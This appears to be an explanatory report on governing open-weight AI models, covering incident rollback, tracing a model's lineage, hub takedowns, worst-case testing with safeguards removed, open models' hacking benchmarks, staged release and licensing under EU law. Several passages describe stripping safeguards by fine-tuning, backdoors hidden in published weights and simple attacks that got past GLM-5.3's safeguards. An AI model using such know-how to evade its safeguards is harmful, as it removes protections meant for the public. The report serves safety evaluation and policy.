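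The survey mostly records what experts said and wrote, so it identifies common difficulties but doesn't show which monitoring methods work best. It also doesn't establish who should monitor a system and who should fix it. When an adopter runs the weights itself, nobody else can do either, so the adopter should name the people responsible before launch.

### Incidents, rollback and replacement

If the assistant starts sending refunds to the wrong accounts, the company must first stop the payments. It should be able to turn off the refund tool while the assistant continues to answer questions. Staff then save the logs, find the affected customers, and rebuild the same version to see whether the fault recurs. They need to agree in advance what triggers each step. One misdirected refund might be enough to suspend the tool, while a rude answer can wait until morning. Someone on duty at night must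 have the authority to take these steps.

Rollback means going back to the last version that worked. An adopter can do this within minutes if it has kept the old weights, instructions, filters and software settings together and has practised switching between versions. Restoring only the weights may not help if a new instruction caused the fault. If the old version has the same fault, the adopter needs a second model that it has already tested or employees who can take over. A model embedded in a larger system may take months to replace, as DoorDash's answers showed, so its adopter needs a manual fallback.

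The same fault may affect other users of the model, but there is no obvious place to warn them. Rao and colleagues list three public incident databases, run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT, and cite a finding that each uses its own criteria. Workshop participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Apart from any legal duty to report, an adopter can help by sending the exact model version and a test case that reproduces the fault to the developer, the host and the site that distributes the model.

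### Why a fix does not reach every copy

OpenAI could undo its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it controlled the computers that ran the model. If it published a corrected version of gpt-oss, hosts would have to install it, people who had published compressed versions would have to compress the new one, and people who had fine-tuned the model would have to repeat their fine-tuning and testing. Adopters of those compressed or fine-tuned versions would then have to download the replacements. If half the parties acted at each of three successive steps, the fix would reach only one in eight copies at the end of the chain.

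No developer has a complete list of the people to notify, either. Some holders of the weights would refuse the fix anyway, particularly if it strengthened a safeguard they wanted to remove. One participant in the NIST workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

### Finding out which model is running

An organisation can install a fix only if it knows where it uses the affected model. It therefore needs an inventory that records each model's name, exact version, source, parent model, later changes, location and the employee in charge. The hardest models to find are those that never went through an approval process, such as one inside a purchased product or an AI service that an employee uses on a personal account. For example, Cursor's customers did not know at first that the company's flagship model was built on a Chinese one.

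A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, and it changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the download is an exact copy. A match doesn't mean the model is safe, because the published file may itself contain a backdoor. A hash also can't link a derivative model to its parent, because compression, fine-tuning or even a change of file format produces a new hash. Customers of an outside host usually can't check the hash.

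Researchers trace a derivative model to its parent by comparing the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative remains much closer to its parent than to an independently trained model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree from weights alone. Comparing two models takes little computation, but comparing every pair among 10,000 models takes about 50 million comparisons. The methods are also less reliable for merged models, models trained on another model's answers, and models whose origin someone has deliberately hidden.

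A developer can also add a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model. Some watermarks change how the software picks each word, and anyone running the weights can switch them off. Others are built into the weights, either as an unusual response to a secret prompt or as a faint pattern in the numbers. These are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging made watermarks undetectable. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model came from somewhere else. Developers don't seem to use these tools much. Casper and colleagues reviewed technical reports for ten popular model families from 2025, and none mentioned any way of tracing the model.

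### What model hubs can remove

Most model downloads come from a few sites, such as Hugging Face, so these are the most practical places to stop a harmful model from spreading further. Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe an early case in *Moderating model marketplaces*. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, used it to post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy that covered this. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with stronger warnings and no interactive demo, but staff eventually blocked all access.

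Hubs have since developed rules on licences, restricted access and automated screening. They can require users to identify themselves before downloading, remove a demo so that only people with some technical skill can use the model, or take the files down. Casper and colleagues report that hubs still struggle to find all the models that break their rules. Taking the files down stops only new downloads from that site, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere under another name.

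An adopter should plan for the possibility that its model will disappear from the hub hosting it. If its servers download the weights again every time they restart, a takedown could stop the service. If they always fetch the newest version, the model's owner could change the system by uploading a version the adopter hasn't tested. Keeping a private copy and specifying the exact version prevents both problems.

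### Refusing updates and finding flaws alone

The GPT-4o episode also shows why an adopter might want control over updates. OpenAI introduced the fault in a central update, whereas an organisation running its own copy of a model could have delayed the update, tested it and declined it.

A developer with many customers, however, is much more likely to notice a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a service that handles ten million a day will produce about 100 examples daily. A clinic with 200 conversations a day will wait 500 days on average for its first example, and may then take it for a one-off mistake. Ten such clinics sharing reports would cut the wait to 50 days, but only if they all run the same version. Each clinic that refuses an update or fine-tunes its own copy therefore gets less help from the others.

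For most small adopters, it is sensible to stay on a widely used version, read the notes for each new release and run the short set of tests before deciding whether to upgrade. They should install security patches for the serving software much sooner than other updates, because those patches fix known ways to break into the computer and rarely change the model's answers.

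## What developers test before releasing weights

An adopter's safeguards protect its own service, but not people harmed with someone else's copy of the model. Only the developer can protect those people, and only before it publishes the weights. It therefore has to find out by then what the model could do if misused. Some developers now run demanding tests for this, but many publish none, and there is no agreement on what result should stop a release.

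### A decision nobody can reverse

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. If it waits a month, the public loses a month of benefits, but the developer can still choose whether to release the model. By early September 2026, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads over the previous month. Some of these were probably automated or repeated, but a single copy is enough for someone to repost the weights after a takedown.

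A release also reaches every kind of user at once. In their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues divide users into four groups. Ordinary users run the model as they find it, skilled developers can fine-tune it on one server, professional teams can retrain it fully, and a few well-resourced groups have as much money, data and computing power as a developer. A closed service can admit some of these groups and refuse others. With open weights, a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else, so a developer can't rely on most users lacking the skill to remove them.

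Some of the misuse has already happened. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. The attack is weaker evidence about open weights, because an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

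### Worst-case tests, the safety gap and marginal risk

In an ordinary safety test, a model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that can't do it. For an open-weight model, that score is only a lower bound on the danger. In a worst-case test, the developer removes the safeguards under secure conditions, sometimes trains the model further in the dangerous subject, and records how many tasks the model completes.

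The safety gap is the difference between the two results:

safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with safeguards

Marginal risk is the extra risk from a release compared with existing models and tools. Suppose testers give three models the same 100 dangerous tasks, and the best model that anyone can already download completes 55 without safeguards.

| Model | Tasks completed with safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap | Compared with the best available model |
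|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 50 | +5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 | +5 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 15 | −35 |

A model's safety gap is the part of its apparent safety that depends on safeguards a modifier can remove. Model A has a large gap and Model B has none, so A looks much safer in an ordinary test even though the two are equally dangerous to release. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger, so a developer planning a bigger model should expect its ordinary tests to become more misleading.

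The last column is only a rough guide to marginal risk. Five extra tasks add little risk if they are easy, but a lot if one of them is the step that had been stopping attackers. The risk also depends on how much the model costs to run. Comparing a release only with closed models can make its marginal risk look too small, because attackers don't yet have the capabilities of a closed model that reliably refuses them, even if it is more capable than any open model.

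Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%, though every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release. But a single developer can't do much about that trend, because its competitors make most of the releases.

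### From gpt-oss to Inkling

OpenAI ran the best-known early worst-case test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open and closed models. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

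The study assumed a skilled and well-funded modifier, which is the right assumption for an open release. But OpenAI designed the test, set the threshold and decided whether to release the model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the test used existing models as a baseline that keeps changing, and that nobody outside the company oversaw it. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have since appeared, as OpenAI had assumed in its test.

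By July 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines had published a fuller example in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes three ways the company assessed its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

- Its own staff tested the models on dangerous subjects, on misuse through tools, and on harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.
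- Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. They looked for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, and signs that the model might scheme or sabotage.
- The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and gave them its tests on weapons and hacking.

None of this revealed a material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation might make harmful abilities more accessible, which comparing scores would miss. But the company published its conclusions without the scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were.

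Thinking Machines trained its altered models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained its versions to become better at the dangerous tasks. The history of GLM-5.3 suggests this difference matters. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from later training. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on software, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier. Testers who had only removed GLM-5.2's refusals in June would have missed most of that increase. Few people who modify models could repeat Z.ai's work, but some governments probably could. Testers who report a worst-case result therefore need to state how much money, data and skill they gave the imaginary attacker.

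Government testers have not filled this gap. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards intact and describes the results as a lower bound. Removing the safeguards would probably have changed the hacking results little, since the model refused none of the exploit-building tasks. It could have mattered more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions, though it answered them more often than the American models did.

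### How well open models can hack

Hacking has the most public evidence of any dangerous subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the British institute AISI, used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI used these comparisons to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

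The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run bank. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models also cost less to run, at $46 for a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either Opus model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

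Later open models did better. The scores below come from Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym: finding known flaws | ExploitBench: building attacks | ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
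| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

Although Z.ai had a model to promote, its ExploitBench figures for the two older open models agree with the 24% and 32% that UK AISI and CAISI measured. GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by less than one percentage point across 1,507 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The open models roughly match the closed ones at finding known flaws but remain well behind at turning flaws into working attacks.

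UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 showed the same weakness. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, the model never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target, while the leading closed models achieved it in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gives it a way in.

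AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Completing a scenario once doesn't show that the model can do so reliably, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

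Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones have stayed close to half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. In July the AI Security Institute (AISI) would not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 on networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, although AISI adds that neither model completed the institute's hardest network. A steady lag gives defenders about the same warning each time, but they have to prepare for increasingly capable attacks.

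### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Developers need more than test scores to decide whether to publish a model. Tse and colleagues propose weighing four factors: the deployment environment (where and how people will use the model), the threat source (who or what might cause harm with it), enabling capability (what the model makes possible without safeguards), and societal resilience (how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm). A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb.

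For a model that can write attacks on hospital software, the environment includes old hospital systems, the threat includes criminal gangs, and the capability is the model's success rate in a worst-case test. The release might be tolerable if hospitals install fixes within days and keep good backups, but it might not be if they take a year to install fixes. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model reaches a given danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor or suspend users after release. They also count openness as a source of resilience when it gives defenders better tools.

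The result places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages or to approved users |
| Red | Crosses a red line, such as a severe hacking or biological risk | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

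The framework sets no units for the four considerations, so two developers could study the same test results and choose different zones. The yellow zone's protections depend mostly on the developer's control over access, which ends when the weights become public. Moving a model through several stages does not in itself make it safer, so to justify releasing the weights, the developer needs evidence that something else has changed, such as better defences or safeguards that modifiers can't easily remove.

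Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use the model first in controlled settings. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reports that Z.ai also acknowledged it would lose control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

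Two weeks is enough to write fixes for some of those flaws, but probably not to get most of those fixes installed. If half of the organisations still exposed to a flaw installed the fix each month, 71% would remain exposed after two weeks, but fewer than 2% after six months. The delay was therefore useful mainly to the partners and to the few projects that could act immediately.

Z.ai has also published little about its safety testing. Tse and colleagues, a group of eight contributors that includes three Z.ai employees, write that the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is a statement the company made on 14 August, before it released the weights. The model card has detailed hacking scores but no refusal rates or worst-case results. This falls short of the framework's own advice, published three months later, to release detailed evaluation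 data with the weights.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues later tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they compared a set of weights with a complete service. But weak safeguards are consistent with what CAISI found in GLM-5.2, and an attacker would also be choosing between weights and a complete service.

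### Other plans for staged release

A year earlier, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had proposed a tiered system in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. Most models would stay fully open. Developers would restrict models that exceed an agreed safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Credentialed researchers could download these restricted models under security rules like those for medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could experiment with them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where people can use a model without obtaining its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier.

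Thinking Machines' policy has more steps. A developer could begin with a small group of users on its own service, then open a monitored service to the public, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and finally publish the weights. Vetted defenders and safety researchers would get deeper access earlier. At each point, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports, and it may never publish the weights.

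| Plan | What decides how open a model should be | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Risk compared with society's resilience | The developer, with outside audits of models that exceed the closed frontier |
| Özcan and colleagues | Shared safety thresholds and tests | Developers, under standards led by public AI safety institutes |
| Thinking Machines | Test results and the readiness of defenders | The developer |

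Özcan and colleagues' plan would do the most to stop developers from assessing their own work, but it depends on standards that don't exist yet. Thinking Machines can follow its policy now, but the company admits it hasn't decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

The intermediate stages also differ in how easily the weights can leak. If one approved researcher leaks a downloaded copy, the model is effectively open. Users of a sandbox or a hosted fine-tuning service have no copy of the weights to leak by accident. These services protect the public better but give adopters less control. A hospital would have to send its data to the developer again, and a bank could lose the version it had tested. Only the final stage guarantees that adopters can keep both their data and their tested version in their own hands.

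### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If a developer could make safeguards hard to remove, it could safely publish more capable models. The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who modifies the model has less dangerous knowledge to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks.

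The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents. A filter for internet text has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, one in 10,000 of them dangerous, and the filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones while wrongly removing 1% of the rest. It would discard about 10 million harmless documents and still leave 1,000 dangerous ones. Researchers don't yet know whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filtering. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until after an expensive training run.

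How well filtering training data works also depends on the subject and the filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works better for whole fields of science than for very narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They add that Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. A model that never learned dangerous information can still use it if a search tool supplies it.

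Hacking is a particularly hard case because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. Moonshot AI says it cut back Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking data, which may have had some effect, but the model is clearly still highly skilled at hacking. Later training also matters, and a developer can at least choose not to have a model practise hacking at that stage. Z.ai's model card describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as "emergent", but Axios reports that the company had the model practise hacking tasks specifically to improve that ability.

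In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the model so that those attempts fail. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge that the model already has. Neither is reliable yet. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which unlearning hid knowledge without removing it, and in which as few as ten unrelated training examples broke leading methods. They also warn that poor tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. For example, a safeguard may resist the attacks its inventors simulated but fail against a slightly different one.

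Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous abilities to a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the release, but this has worked only in small models. Another approach they are pursuing is to encrypt the weights so that only authorised people can run or change them, but nobody has demonstrated this on a model near the frontier.

Enough further training can restore any ability, so even a good safeguard only makes its own removal more expensive. Developers should therefore report what testers needed to remove it, such as the amount of data, computing and expert time. A safeguard that costs $100 to remove would stop almost no determined attacker. One that costs $10 million would stop most criminals but might not stop a government, and if that government published the model with the safeguard removed, the safeguard would no longer stop anyone else.

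### Whether to withhold the most capable models

The main example of a developer withholding a model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks by itself. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the company gave access to selected defenders instead of the public. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to deeplearning.ai's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

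The July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, gives the fullest statement of the opposing view. It concedes that open weights carry real risks and that developers can't control the weights after release, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also be breached or misused. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI among the signatories. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it similarly argued that an open world needs "an open shield".

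The attack on Hugging Face supports the letter's argument, since closed models carried it out and the company's staff relied on an open-weight model to investigate it. A programme for selected defenders would not necessarily have helped, because whoever runs it has to decide in advance who deserves access. Large software companies are obvious choices, but a regional hospital or a foreign ministry may be left out.

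Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, the skill to train and run AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. If the same few companies also decide which outsiders may use the strongest models, they gain influence over their customers' security. Özcan and colleagues reply that open release also leaves the decision to private developers, each of which judges its own model while the public bears the consequences.

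Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia and Amazon earn money when people run open ones. OpenAI signed the letter, and its president issued the warning.

Some early evidence suggested that the alarm was excessive for Kimi K3, but it does not extend to GLM-5.3. The deeplearning.ai article points out that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 scored much higher on the same benchmark, and Irregular then found that GLM-5.3 could complete some attacks from start to finish. Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least as worrying. None of these tests measures how much real crime the models have caused or how many attacks defenders have prevented with them.

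For hacking, the evidence favours delaying release by months instead of two weeks, so that defenders have time to use the model and distribute fixes. The case for withholding a model permanently is weaker. If one developer withholds a model and open models continue to trail closed ones by about half a year, another developer will probably publish something similar before long. Permanent withholding would work only if nearly every capable developer did it, including those in China.

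A few months' delay gives less protection against biological threats than against hacking, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than software fixes, though better screening of synthetic DNA orders would help. Filtering the training data also seems to work better for biology than for hacking. A developer that has neither filtered its biology data nor run a worst-case test in biology has a poor case for releasing a model near the frontier, however useful the model would be for computer security.

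## Licences, liability and legal duties

Developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights, but they can attach legal terms to it, and governments add duties of their own. The developer's terms are hard to enforce, and people often drop them when they modify and repost a model. Public law applies to adopters more reliably, but it often leaves open who pays when several parties contributed to the same harm.

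### Permissive licences, custom licences and use policies

A licence gives people permission to do things that the owner could otherwise forbid. The best-known permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, were written for software. They let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work, as long as any copies they pass on include the licence text and copyright notices. Both state that the work comes without any warranty.

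Custom licences add conditions. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, mentions limits on commercial use and volume, branding rules, and bans on using a model's answers to train a competing model. Mistral's clause on hosted access to Large 4 is one such condition. Another family, the Responsible AI Licences, forbids using a model for particular purposes. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses as examples, and adds that these licences made it possible to release some well-known models, such as BLOOM.

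An acceptable use policy can be part of the licence or a separate document. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models, and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons. A company that uses many models, as DoorDash does, may therefore have to follow many different lists of restrictions. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

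### Why a use policy may not bind

Chae and colleagues give several reasons why Alibaba might have no legal remedy if a company downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and uses it for something that Alibaba's separate usage policy forbids.

The company may never have agreed to the policy. An open-source licence is a grant that takes effect without anyone accepting it, but a policy that restricts people usually needs their agreement, as a contract does. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to if the user had no real notice of them. Alibaba's model cards don't mention the Qwen policy.

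The policy also conflicts with the licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the work, and none of its conditions for passing the work on concerns the purpose of the use. The company could reply that Alibaba's licence already permits what its policy forbids.

Finally, Alibaba may not hold copyright in its models' weights. Open-source licences rely on copyright. Someone who breaks a licence condition is using the work without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement even without a contract. But copyright generally requires a human author, and an algorithm sets a model's weights. Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to protect weights than source code, though there is no settled precedent. Without copyright, Alibaba would have to prove a contract, and it has none with someone who got the weights from a third party.

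Developers can remove the conflict by writing the use policy into a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama, but the doubt about copyright remains. The Swiss developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) kept the Apache licence and put the weights behind a download page that records each user's agreement to the use policy. This record helps prove what the first downloader agreed to. But the Apache licence still lets that person republish the weights, so the next user may never see the policy.

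Even a binding policy has little effect on someone the developer can't observe. It matters more to ordinary companies, which have reputations and assets to lose. They would be wise to follow a published policy, because complying usually costs much less than contesting it in court.

### How terms disappear downstream

Many uploaders label a model "MIT" or "Apache 2.0" without including the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models on Hugging Face that had permissive labels. Of these, 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 permissively labelled applications on GitHub. Prominent organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of them had both.

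Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text, people who use a model may fall outside the licence and have no permission. That is possible, but a developer that had labelled its own model "MIT" would struggle to justify suing someone for relying on that label. The greater danger is that the uploader had no right to choose the label, for example because the original model had a stricter licence. If copyright doesn't protect weights, nobody needs a copyright licence to use them, so the missing text matters less.

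The audit also found that only 5.75% of applications kept the copyright notice of a model they used, even when the model's developer had supplied one. The other applications probably didn't all breach a licence. Jewitt and colleagues identified applications by finding code that loads a model, and such code often downloads the weights when it runs, so the application itself may not include a copy. The MIT and Apache licences require notices from people who pass on copies, and a company that runs a model internally doesn't pass on copies.

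Restrictions on use disappear in a similar way. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,916 models with such restrictions and about 134,000 of their descendants on Hugging Face. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is a modification such as a fine-tune, a merge or a compression. At that rate, about one model in eight would still show a restriction after four steps.

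Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a model. The terms were clear for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% at seven steps. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", the point at which at least 80% of models become impossible to judge. The problem starts well before that point, because the terms were already unclear for most direct descendants. The share with clear terms didn't fall steadily and was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps.

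A restriction that no longer appears on a model card may still apply, so an adopter can break a rule it had no practical way of finding. Xu and colleagues simulated two remedies. Making derivative models inherit their parents' terms helped only if the hosting site enforced the rule almost perfectly, partly because some parents have no terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare terms worked with moderate enforcement. Until hosting sites require such declarations, an adopter should save the licence text, notices and download date for its model and every known parent.

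### Missing indemnity

Companies that sell access to closed models often promise to defend customers who are sued over the model's output, a promise called an indemnity. Cooley warns that organisations running open weights themselves may have no such protection if the output copies somebody's work or is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory.

Most copyright lawsuits over training data so far have targeted developers, so the immediate risk to an adopter is fairly small. The risk is larger for a company that publishes what the model writes, such as a newspaper or a software firm, than for one that uses the model to sort support tickets. An adopter can get some protection by paying a host to run the model, since Cooley notes that hosts may offer contractual safeguards and support. The adopter should check whether those safeguards cover the model's answers or only the reliability of the servers.

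### What EU law requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law that deals directly with open models. Under the Act, a model's "provider" is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the developer that uploads a model to Hugging Face as its provider, not Hugging Face. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

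Providers of models with open-source licences are excused from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The developers of Apertus 1.5, who publish all their data, used the Commission's template to prepare a summary.

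The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Once the weights are published, protecting them from theft makes little sense, but the other duties still apply.

The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly in commercial matters. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits a model to research, requires a new agreement above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Mistral's hosting clause appears to impose the last of these restrictions, so Mistral probably can't claim the exemption for Large 4. The Commission does allow companies to sell optional services alongside a free model, which helps Amazon. It is more lenient than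 the Open Source Initiative on safety, accepting proportionate restrictions on uses that endanger public safety or fundamental rights, while the initiative's definition requires permission for any purpose.

The exemption leaves some adopters worse off. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation for companies that build on a model covers its intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. A hospital that builds on a closed model is entitled to this information, but one that builds on an exempt open model gets it only if the developer chooses to supply it. The Commission argues that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already provides transparency. But the tests for backdoors and political slant showed that having the weights doesn't tell an adopter what the developer trained into them.

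Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop new downloads and hosted access but could not delete existing copies. Companies that build on a model can also put formal pressure on its provider by filing a complaint.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

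In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original.

A common estimate of that computing is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

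Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the one-third threshold at 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model once on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one 50,000th of the threshold. The modifier would need to train on about five trillion tokens to reach it.

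If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, a lower limit can apply, which is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. A modifier training the same 70-billion-parameter model would reach that limit after about 79 billion tokens instead of five trillion. Customers of a developer that doesn't disclose its computing can therefore become responsible for a model after much less training, although ordinary fine-tuning would still fall far below the limit.

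The Commission admits that few modifications currently qualify. A project such as Composer 2, for which Anysphere extensively trained a Moonshot AI model, is more likely to qualify than a company's customer-service model. A modifier that qualifies has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

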